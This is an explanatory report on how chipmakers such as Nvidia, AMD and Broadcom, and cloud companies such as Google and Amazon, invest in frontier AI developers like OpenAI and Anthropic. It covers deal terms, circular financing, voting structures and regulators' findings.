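# Chipmakers' investments in frontier AI developers and their effect on the diversity of those developers

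## Why would a chipmaker buy shares in its own customers?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known. These developers depend on specialised chips, and several companies that design those chips now own part of the developers. Nvidia, the largest seller, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, invested in Anthropic before Nvidia did.

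Economists call a chipmaker that buys shares in its customers a strategic investor. It may gain on the shares, but unlike a venture capital fund, which has only the shares, it also gains through its main business, here by selling or renting chips to the company it funds. The practice of operating companies taking minority stakes in start-ups is called corporate venture capital.

### What the chips do, and who supplies them

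An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers as the model works through huge quantities of text and other data. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding up the results. The multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at the same time. Chips built for this are called accelerators. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia first sold for video games. SOMO's *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, a critical study by a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, dates their use in AI to 2012, when researchers found that GPUs also suited training AI systems.

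A rough calculation shows why a developer needs so many chips. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 according to the research group Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales*, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The run would take one chip about 8,000 years, so finishing it in a month would take 100,000 chips. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold four million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the chips for this run would cost $2.5 billion, before servers, cabling, buildings and electricity. Developers spread that cost over many runs and over the work of answering users, but the total has kept growing. Piyush Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence*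 (2026) cites an estimate that the computing used in training has doubled about every six months during the deep learning era.

Several companies work on a chip before a developer can use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the process in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Huang. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC produces the processor and packages it with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Other manufacturers in Taiwan then assemble the finished chips into racks. Some steps depend on very few suppliers. By Akimitsu's figures, TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging, those three memory makers supply their entire market, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

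Most of the racks go to cloud companies, which house and power them and rent out the computing time. Epoch AI estimates that five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Smaller firms known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, also buy Nvidia chips and rent them out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing time from cloud companies and, as Epoch AI notes, own very little of the computing power they use. Calling them the chipmaker's customers is therefore slightly loose, because much of what they spend reaches the chipmaker only after a cloud company has taken its share.

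Measured in H100 equivalents, Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), an explainer from November, gives a similar share of three-fifths. The higher figures often quoted, of 80 to 90% or more, generally describe narrower markets, such as data-centre GPUs, which leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

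Nvidia's GPUs compete with AMD's GPUs and with custom chips. AMD, like Nvidia, sells its GPUs on the open market, and its quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese survey of Nvidia's competitors. Among the custom chips are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps other companies build custom chips. Google sets the architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. OpenAI is also developing a chip with Broadcom. Custom chips are serious competitors at the frontier, where Anthropic runs its models on TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's GPUs, and Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

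### Three positions from which to invest

Nvidia and AMD sell chips and have no leading model of their own, so a developer's success doesn't hurt their business. Nearly every developer is also a possible buyer.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips and rent out computing, but they also build models that compete with those of the developers they fund. If Anthropic wins a large business customer from Gemini, Google loses that sale but may earn part of the revenue back, because Anthropic rents Google's TPUs and Google owns some of Anthropic's shares. Whether such an investor wants the developer to succeed depends on whether it gains more from the developer's sales than it loses to them, and that can change from year to year.

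Broadcom, by contrast, co-designs custom chips and depends on a few very large orders, each for a chip that no other customer can use. The risk is that a customer will be unable to pay, and the natural remedy is to help finance the order, for example through deferred payment or a guarantee. This is vendor financing, an old practice in which a supplier provides the money or credit that a customer uses to buy from it, and it does not require buying shares.

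### What the investor gets

Huang's explanation starts with AI developers' need for money. He told Patel he had once wrongly assumed that they could raise it from venture capitalists "like all companies do", but no venture fund would put $5 billion to $10 billion into an AI lab. Google and Amazon realized this sooner and invested early, Huang said, "so that Anthropic, in return, used their compute".

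This is the plainest statement of the motive from anyone in the industry, and it is about which chips developers use. Huang also claimed in the interview that Anthropic accounts for all the growth of TPUs and Trainium, and said he would not make the same mistake again. The claim about growth is too strong, since Google also uses TPUs for most of its own work, and Huang has an interest in presenting his rivals' success as a single exception. Even a weaker version would mean that one early stake helped to establish two competing lines of chips.

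The hope of countering rivals also helps explain why Nvidia invests in much smaller companies. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia was the leading funder of a group of new research labs that hope to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic, including Reflection AI, where it supplied $800 million of a $2 billion round. The site suggested that Nvidia was cultivating other customers because its biggest ones were hedging, with OpenAI promising to buy from AMD and both OpenAI and Meta designing their own chips. AMD was in talks to invest in one of the same labs, Humans&.

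Software helps keep developers on Nvidia's chips once they have started using them. Code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs, does not run directly on other makers' chips, so a start-up that builds everything on CUDA faces a costly rewrite if it wants to leave. SOMO therefore treats early investment as a way of securing later sales. The argument is weaker for the largest developers. Patel pointed out to Huang that they can afford to write their own low-level code, and that Anthropic already uses three kinds of chip. Huang replied that Nvidia's engineers, working inside the labs, often make a model run twice as fast. If he is right, expert help ties frontier developers to Nvidia more than incompatible code does, and a supplier can offer that help without owning shares in them.

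Critics concentrate on demand. Nvidia gives a developer money, the developer spends it on Nvidia's chips, and the same money comes back as revenue. The Decoder's *Nvidia pumps over 40 billion dollars into AI partners* (2026) relays the charge that such deals, particularly those with neoclouds, amount to financing Nvidia's own sales in advance. The sums are simple. Let I be the investment, f the fraction of it that goes on Nvidia chips the developer would not otherwise have bought, and m Nvidia's gross margin, the part of the price left after the cost of making the chip. The real cost of the stake is then

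I × (1 − f × m).

If Nvidia's margin is 70%, roughly what Huang accepted in the interview, and the developer spends the whole investment on additional Nvidia chips, a $1 billion stake costs Nvidia $300 million, a discount no venture fund can get.

But this depends on f, which may be close to zero while chips are scarce. Huang told Patel that Nvidia has a shortage of GPUs, does not raise prices when demand rises, and broadly fills orders on a first come, first served basis. If so, a chip that a funded developer does not buy will go to someone else at the same price, and the investment adds almost nothing to this year's sales. The worry about demand makes more sense over several years. By the time of the interview, Nvidia had promised almost $100 billion to foundries, memory makers and packaging firms, and Huang said that suppliers expand for Nvidia because they trust it to sell what they make.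 With commitments of that size, Nvidia needs buyers who will still be solvent when the chips arrive.

Such investments also make a downturn worse for the chipmaker. In *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026), equity analyst James Kisner said that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of "generating their own demand", and that the company would be hurt by both lower chip sales and falling share values if AI spending faltered.

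Investing may also help a chipmaker learn what future models will need. Designers settle a chip's features well before it ships, and Nvidia now promises a new generation every year, so early knowledge of how developers plan to train their models is very valuable. There is little evidence that owning shares is how chipmakers get this knowledge. Huang described an "insane" number of Nvidia engineers assigned to the labs, and they presumably learn much of this through their work, whoever owns the lab. A stake may make a developer more willing to talk, but it is hard to say more than that.

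A chipmaker may also buy shares to make a profit. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, almost twelve times as much as in the same period a year earlier. Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia's shareholdings produced a net gain of $1.8 billion in the last three of those months, after a $1 billion loss on holdings that have no market price. Its revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion. One quarter is a poor guide to investments of this kind, which may pay off all at once when a developer lists its shares. Still, the gain was small compared with the chip business, and a company in that position will naturally judge a stake by its effect on chip sales.

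### "We don't pick winners"

Nvidia says it favours no one. "We don't pick winners," Huang told Patel, and he said of the companies that build foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on, "when I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them." His reason was partly modesty about predicting which companies will succeed. When Nvidia began, he said, there were 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, Nvidia's design was wrong, and anyone choosing a survivor would have put it last.

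He also called the policy imperative to the business. Patel put the five largest cloud companies' share of Nvidia's revenue at 60%. Buyers that big can bargain, and they can design their own chips. Nvidia is safer with many customers than with a few, so it has an interest in keeping many developers in business. Its record fits the statement reasonably well. SOMO counted 241 companies that Nvidia backed between 2021 and 2025, and found that it had invested in nine of the ten best-funded start-ups on a *Forbes* list of leading private AI companies.

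Nvidia's support for all developers has limits. In the same interview, Huang said that Nvidia makes sure American labs hear about new technology first and get the first chance to buy it. Nvidia can also back every developer without backing them equally. An investor that holds shares in every competitor creates what economists call common ownership, which raises the concern that those competitors may compete less with one another.

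### Diversity and independence

Whether funding every developer promotes diversity depends on what diversity means. It can mean the number of independent developers, which falls from five to four if two merge. It can also mean how evenly activity is spread among them. Four developers with a quarter of all users each make a more diverse field than four of which one has 90%. Finally, it can mean how much their technical and safety approaches differ. Four equally sized developers would be diverse by the first two measures but hardly at all by the third if they trained the same kind of model on the same chips and tested it for danger in the same way.

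The number of AI developers and the variety among them can move in opposite directions. A chip seller has good reason to want many developers but no obvious reason to want unusual ones. SOMO argues that Nvidia's money pushes AI towards methods that need a great many chips over methods that need fewer. A lab whose method needed only a tenth as many chips might be an excellent investment for a venture fund but a doubtful one for Nvidia.

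Independence is a developer's ability to make decisions about suppliers, research, releases and safety policy without needing an outside investor's consent. For example, a developer that wants to delay a model for three more months of safety tests is independent in that respect if its managers can decide to do so, but not if an investor can refuse, however small the investor's stake. Independence comes in degrees, and a developer may be free to set its safety policy but have little choice over whose chips it uses.

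Judging these investments requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and Huang's account makes that comparison harder. If venture funds could never have paid for OpenAI or Anthropic, those developers might not have existed without chipmakers' money. The question is whether chipmakers' stakes leave fewer independent frontier developers, or developers that work more alike, than there would otherwise be. If they do, a further question is whether that makes AI development safer or more dangerous.

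## Who has invested in whom, and on what terms?

Nvidia's holdings in other companies grew from about $7 billion in July 2025 to $99 billion a year later, according to *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026), which attributes both figures to Nvidia's quarterly filing. *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that the total had reached $109.7 billion by 25 October 2026, with $44.2 billion in marketable securities, mainly shares in listed companies, and $65.5 billion in non-marketable securities, mainly shares in private companies.

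The July total included about $3 billion of equity-method investments, which are larger stakes that the owner values by its share of the other company's profits. The October total leaves them out. Without them, the total rose from about $96 billion to $109.7 billion over those three months, and private companies account for all of the increase.

Investments in frontier developers make up only part of these totals. Dina lists Nvidia's largest disclosed American shareholdings at the end of June 2026: $30 billion in the chip manufacturer Intel, $21 billion in SpaceX, and between $2 billion and $5 billion each in CoreWeave, Coherent, Synopsys and Nokia. Coherent makes optical parts for data centres and Synopsys sells chip-design software, so Nvidia buys from them. Rising share prices also inflate the total. For example, Nvidia paid $5 billion for its Intel stake. The most useful figure for investment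 in developers comes from Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who told analysts that the company had put nearly $50 billion into frontier AI labs.

Osmonbekov notes that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies in the nine months to 25 October, nearly as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own. *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), cites a further $20 billion of equity commitments that Nvidia reported in November.

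### The main deals

Companies often announce a maximum investment and pay part of it later, so the table lists the announced maximum separately from the amount paid. Contracts usually state computing capacity in gigawatts (GW), which measure the electrical power that the chips and their cooling use. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Investor | Developer | Date | Announced | Paid | Instrument | Linked purchase |
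|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | September 2025 | Up to $100bn | Nothing | Letter of intent | At least 10 GW of Nvidia systems |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | February 2026 | $30bn | Most or all | Shares | 5 GW of Nvidia capacity |
| Amazon | OpenAI | February 2026 | $50bn | $15bn at first, $35bn on conditions | Shares | $100bn more cloud spending over eight years |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | From 2019 | $13bn | $11.6bn by September 2025 | Shares | $250bn of cloud computing |
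| AMD | OpenAI | October 2025 | Up to 160m AMD shares | In steps | Warrant for OpenAI | 6 GW of AMD GPUs |
| AMD | Meta | February 2026 | Up to 160m AMD shares | In steps | Warrant for Meta | 6 GW of AMD GPUs |
| Google | Anthropic | From 2023 | About $43bn | About $33bn | Non-voting shares | At least $121.3bn to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | From 2023 | In stages | About $18bn | Convertible notes and non-voting shares | At least $110bn to April 2036 |
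| Nvidia | Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to $10bn | Part by February 2026 | Shares | $30bn of Microsoft cloud computing on Nvidia chips |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | November 2026 | $10bn | $10bn | Non-voting shares | None in the announcement |
| AMD | Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to $5bn | $2.5bn | Non-voting shares | Supply of AMD hardware |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | March 2026 | Up to $42bn | Nothing by 30 September | Convertible notes | $125.2bn lease of TPUs |
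| Broadcom | Anthropic | November 2026 | $1bn | $1bn | Non-voting shares | The same lease |
| Nvidia | xAI | January 2026 | Not given | Not given | Shares | Nvidia GPUs for xAI's data centres |
| Nvidia | Mistral | September 2025 | Part of a €1.7bn round | Not given | Shares | Nvidia chips for Mistral's own cloud |
| Nvidia | Reflection AI | October 2025 | $800m (press report) | Not given | Shares | Not given |
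| Nvidia | Thinking Machines | July 2025, March 2026 | Not given | Not given | Shares | At least 1 GW of Nvidia systems |
| Nvidia | Poolside | October 2025 | Up to $1bn (talks) | Not given | Shares | Not given |

The gaps come partly from disclosure rules. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, with everything its partners filed with the American securities regulator in 2026. Both sides named only four of the 18 relationships between them. Nvidia last named Anthropic in a November 2025 filing. Each company judges which ties are large enough to name, and a stake that matters a great deal to a developer can be minor for a company of Nvidia's size.

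### OpenAI

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a non-binding letter of intent. OpenAI would install at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as the systems came into use, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told analysts the month before that a gigawatt of data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. On those figures Nvidia would have supplied a little under 30% of what OpenAI paid for its products.

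The two companies never turned the letter into a contract on those terms. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into a $110 billion funding round. It must have paid most of this by the summer, because Kress's figure of nearly $50 billion would be hard to reach otherwise. Huang said in March that the full $100 billion was probably no longer possible, since OpenAI was expected to list its shares. Under the letter, Nvidia would have invested in stages as each gigawatt of its chips was installed. In the funding round it bought shares alongside Amazon and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and OpenAI separately announced that it would use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity.

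Nvidia has since supported OpenAI mainly through its own creditworthiness. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI plans to rent. OpenAI lacks an investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a stronger company to back the debt. In July 2026 newspapers reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. By mid-August the proposal had shrunk to less than $120 billion, as Dina recounts in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026).

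The guarantee Nvidia signed that month is capped at $105 billion. It supports the land, power supply and buildings for about 4.25 GW, but not the chips. In exchange, the campus will house only Nvidia's equipment under 20-year leases, according to NVIDIA's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026). The obligation takes effect in phases as buildings become ready, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, according to the company's statement quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27*. It shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 GW.

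Nvidia's guarantees, including smaller ones for other partners, had a total ceiling of $118 billion on 25 October, and Nvidia had paid nothing under any of them, EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). A further plan, in which Nvidia would help arrange up to $350 billion for OpenAI's chip purchases at the site, was still a proposal in August.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI is larger than Nvidia's. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion at first and the rest once certain conditions were met. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years and to use 2 GW of Trainium capacity. Microsoft, which designs the Maia accelerator, has the oldest of the large stakes. It held about 27% of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025. Amazon, Microsoft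 and Nvidia all own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In AMD's deal with OpenAI, by contrast, the chipmaker gives its own shares to the developer. In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. AMD releases the first block of shares when it has delivered the first gigawatt of GPUs, and the rest as OpenAI's purchases grow to 6 GW. The first gigawatt is expected in the second half of 2026 (James, *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*). AMD's share price must also pass a series of targets, the last at $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

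The warrant is in effect a discount that AMD pays in shares, and it grows with the size of OpenAI's order. AMD gets no stake or vote in OpenAI, and AMD's other shareholders bear the cost because their stakes are diluted. The warrant also gives OpenAI a reason to want AMD to succeed, since it is worth most if AMD sells many chips to other customers too. Meta obtained a warrant on very similar terms in February 2026.

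### Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies at the public price of $83 a share. According to Cape Fear Advisors, which cites the final prospectus, Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC $500 million. All seven received Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as "primarily strategic business partners". Even without a general vote, a chipmaker may have influence through its contracts.

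Almost half of the $26 billion placement replaced money that Google and AMD had already promised. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion on certain conditions, and its purchase cut this to $10 billion. AMD had agreed in July to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that. Anthropic gained by getting the money at once and without the conditions, but adding the placement to the earlier announcements counts $12.5 billion twice.

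In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that Nvidia's $10 billion purchase a year later was connected to that agreement. The agreement can cover only part of the purchase, because Anthropic said its February 2026 funding round already included some of the money that Nvidia and Microsoft had promised. Nvidia's total investment in Anthropic is therefore between $10 billion and $20 billion.

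Anthropic's previous round had the same overlap. The company raised $65 billion in May 2026, and Anthropic (2026) stated that $15 billion of this came from investments that large cloud companies had already committed, including $5 billion from Amazon. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also invested in the round.

Google and Amazon remain Anthropic's largest outside owners by a wide margin. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, estimates that Amazon had paid about $18 billion for its stake and Google about $33 billion. At $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Nvidia's gains on shares are small compared with its chip sales, but Amazon's and Google's gains on these stakes are not.

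Much of the value of Amazon's position in Anthropic comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that $6.2 billion of these notes convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At the offering price those shares were worth $152.8 billion. Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, but a cap on its ownership limits how many it can convert at any one time. On 30 September Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

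Anthropic must pay for these purchase commitments whether or not it uses the computing. It has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033. Google's investment so far equals about 27% of what Anthropic has committed to pay it, and Amazon's about 16%.

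### xAI and the smaller developers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, named Nvidia as a strategic investor in its $20 billion round of January 2026 without giving Nvidia's contribution. SpaceX bought xAI the next month and has since listed its shares. The $21 billion SpaceX holding in Nvidia's June disclosure is therefore partly a stake in a frontier developer and partly one in rockets and satellites, and the value of the AI business inside it is anyone's estimate. SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic, which has announced access to GPUs in SpaceX's Colossus data centres.

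Nvidia also took part in the €1.7 billion round that the French developer Mistral announced in September 2025. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, led the round. Nvidia and AMD both invested in the $2 billion first round of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff. In March 2026 Nvidia invested again, and Thinking Machines agreed to deploy at least 1 GW of Nvidia systems. Neither company disclosed the amount. The remaining developers are Reflection AI and Poolside, which makes coding models. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Nvidia planned to invest up to $1 billion in Poolside, but this should be treated as talks rather than a finished deal.

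Nvidia's money can be a large part of a smaller developer's total funding. Based on reported figures, Nvidia supplied 40% of Reflection's round, compared with 27% of OpenAI's. A gigawatt is also a far larger undertaking for Thinking Machines than for OpenAI, whose plans run to tens of gigawatts.

### One deal, step by step

Broadcom's dealings with Anthropic combine shares, loans and chip sales. The prospectus and its attached contracts give most of the terms, though Anthropic blacked out some prices.

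A subsidiary of Anthropic is leasing TPU equipment from Broadcom for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion, an average of about $25 billion a year, or $6.3 billion a quarter. Broadcom has to pay its own suppliers for the equipment before it receives most of this rent.

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, enough to cover about a third of the rent, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The loan involves no cash. Anthropic can use the notes only to cover its quarterly lease payments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). When it does, Broadcom receives a promise of later payment in place of rent. Interest runs at 9% a year, or 13% during a period of breach, and is added to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion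 after five years at the lower rate. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom might come to own much more of Anthropic than it does today.

The equity is a small addition. Broadcom's $1 billion share purchase would cover about two weeks' rent.

If Anthropic used the whole loan, Broadcom's credit would cover $42 billion of the $125.2 billion in rent, and its share purchase would cover another $1 billion. The remaining $82 billion would have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

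Anthropic may never draw on the loan. By 30 September it had issued no notes to Broadcom, and Amazon held all its outstanding notes. Anthropic estimates that the November share sale will leave it with about $117 billion after costs, so it has little reason to borrow at 9%. The loan would also be an unreliable reserve in a crisis. According to Reuters, certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and also limit Anthropic's ability to use the notes to pay it. Anthropic has also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit.

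Broadcom told investors in an April filing that use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Reuters expects Anthropic to become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business in 2027.

### How circular is the money?

Critics call such arrangements circular financing. Kress has called Nvidia's investing a flywheel, meaning that each turn drives the next. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, calls it overreaching.

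The figures do not support the charge that chipmakers' revenue is largely their own money coming back. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October and $96.2 billion in the quarter before, which brings the total for the first nine months of its financial year to about $293 billion. Over the same months it spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies, a fifth of that revenue. A good part of that spending went to companies that sell to Nvidia, and developers will spend the rest over several years. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI equals about a tenth of the nine-month revenue.

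Suppliers' money is an even smaller share of total commitments at Anthropic. Zinner puts those commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. The suppliers' $26 billion is about 3% of the total. If Anthropic meets those commitments, nearly all the money will have come from customers and from investors that are not its suppliers.

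Nvidia's deals with some neoclouds are more literally circular. It sells them chips and has promised to rent computing from them, so it pays to use chips it sold. Those rental commitments stood at $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October. Because they stretch into the 2030s, they too are small compared with Nvidia's revenue.

The charge is stronger when it concerns credit. A company pays nothing on the day it signs a guarantee, and the guarantee does not appear among its share purchases, but it can make possible a project that lenders would otherwise refuse or finance only at a much higher rate. The financing of an earlier set of TPUs for Anthropic allows a rough test. A separate company borrowed $34.5 billion from outside investors to buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, Broadcom supported $30 billion of the debt,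 which lowered the interest rate, and lenders took the other $4.5 billion on Anthropic's credit alone. So some outside lenders will finance a frontier developer's chips without a supplier's help, but nobody knows how many would have done so for the full amount, or at what interest rate.

Developers receive and use the chips in these deals, but credit from the supplier changes who loses money if a developer cannot pay. In an ordinary cash sale, the chipmaker has been paid, and the buyer and its lenders bear the risk. When the chipmaker provides a loan or guarantee, it still bears some of that risk after reporting the sale as revenue.

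Nvidia's Ohio guarantee shows why a chipmaker might accept this. Nvidia expects each generation of its equipment at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At its latest gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia would earn between $112 billion and $150 billion on one generation before operating costs, so the first installation could cover the whole $105 billion. This calculation assumes that only OpenAI would be in trouble, but if OpenAI stopped paying its rent, Nvidia would probably be losing orders from other developers at the same time. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was committing much of its balance sheet and that "Broadcom is having to follow suit".

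## How much say does an investor without votes have?

Votes give shareholders formal control by letting them elect directors and approve large decisions such as mergers. Practical influence comes from supplying things a company can't easily replace, such as chips, credit, customers or new investment, and doesn't require owning shares. Chipmakers have very little formal control over the leading developers. Their practical influence is harder to measure and depends heavily on how many other suppliers and investors a developer has.

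### Anthropic's voting structure

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes five classes of share, which separate votes from profits almost completely.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
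| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share, and it would win an ordinary vote even against an investor that owned every Class A share. The trust is a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it can remove the directors it elects.

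Before the November share sale, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its capital and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final figures were slightly lower, but the two companies together own more than a quarter of Anthropic and have no ordinary votes. Google's contract also caps its stake at 15%, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Google's latest purchase had exceeded that cap, Google would have lent the remaining money instead, so the cap limits its ownership more than its funding.

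These investors lose little by giving up votes, because Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The buyer gets the votes, so the partner can expect roughly the market price.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Any fight for control would be among the founders, the employees and the trust, none of which includes a chipmaker.

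Chipmakers have formal rights as lenders, such as Broadcom's right to charge Anthropic more interest during a breach. These rights matter little while a developer is doing well, but they could matter more than votes in a crisis.

### OpenAI and Mistral

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the board of OpenAI's business since the reorganisation of October 2025, and Microsoft's stake of about 27% does not give it control. Less is publicly known about Nvidia's rights. Reuters reported that the shares Nvidia was to receive under its September 2025 letter of intent would carry no votes, but that letter never became a contract.

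OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known example of what an investor can do without votes. The non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday and told Microsoft, which had no board seat, only shortly beforehand. By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Nadella also said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Within five days of the dismissal the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

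Microsoft could not prevent OpenAI's board from dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, but it offered to hire him and the staff who wanted to follow him. The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, its own data centres and the ability to hire hundreds of researchers. Its stake added very little to that threat. The offer would have achieved nothing if the staff had not wanted Altman back.

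A smaller developer may give an investor a more regular role. ASML led Mistral's September 2025 funding round and announced that it would own about 11% of the company and take a seat on its strategic committee. ASML does not design accelerators, so it has less interest than Nvidia in which chips Mistral buys. Nvidia invested in the same round, but its rights cannot be inferred from ASML's seat.

### What American regulators found in 2025

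In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The documents go up to September 2024, and the staff hid many details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding describes.

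At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that companies had used such rights to differing degrees. Microsoft held a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up in 2024. One person also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

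Other terms affected what developers could sell and where. OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or keep a much better model for its own service. A developer with a finished model might therefore have to wait until the partner's cloud was ready, which gave the partner some influence over release timing.

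The developers also promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. According to public reports, Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon before Amazon invested a second $4 billion, and it committed at least $3 billion to Google, which had invested $2.55 billion. One cloud company listed the spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. A cloud company, possibly the same one, reasoned that if the developer failed, the company could use the equipment itself or rent it to others.

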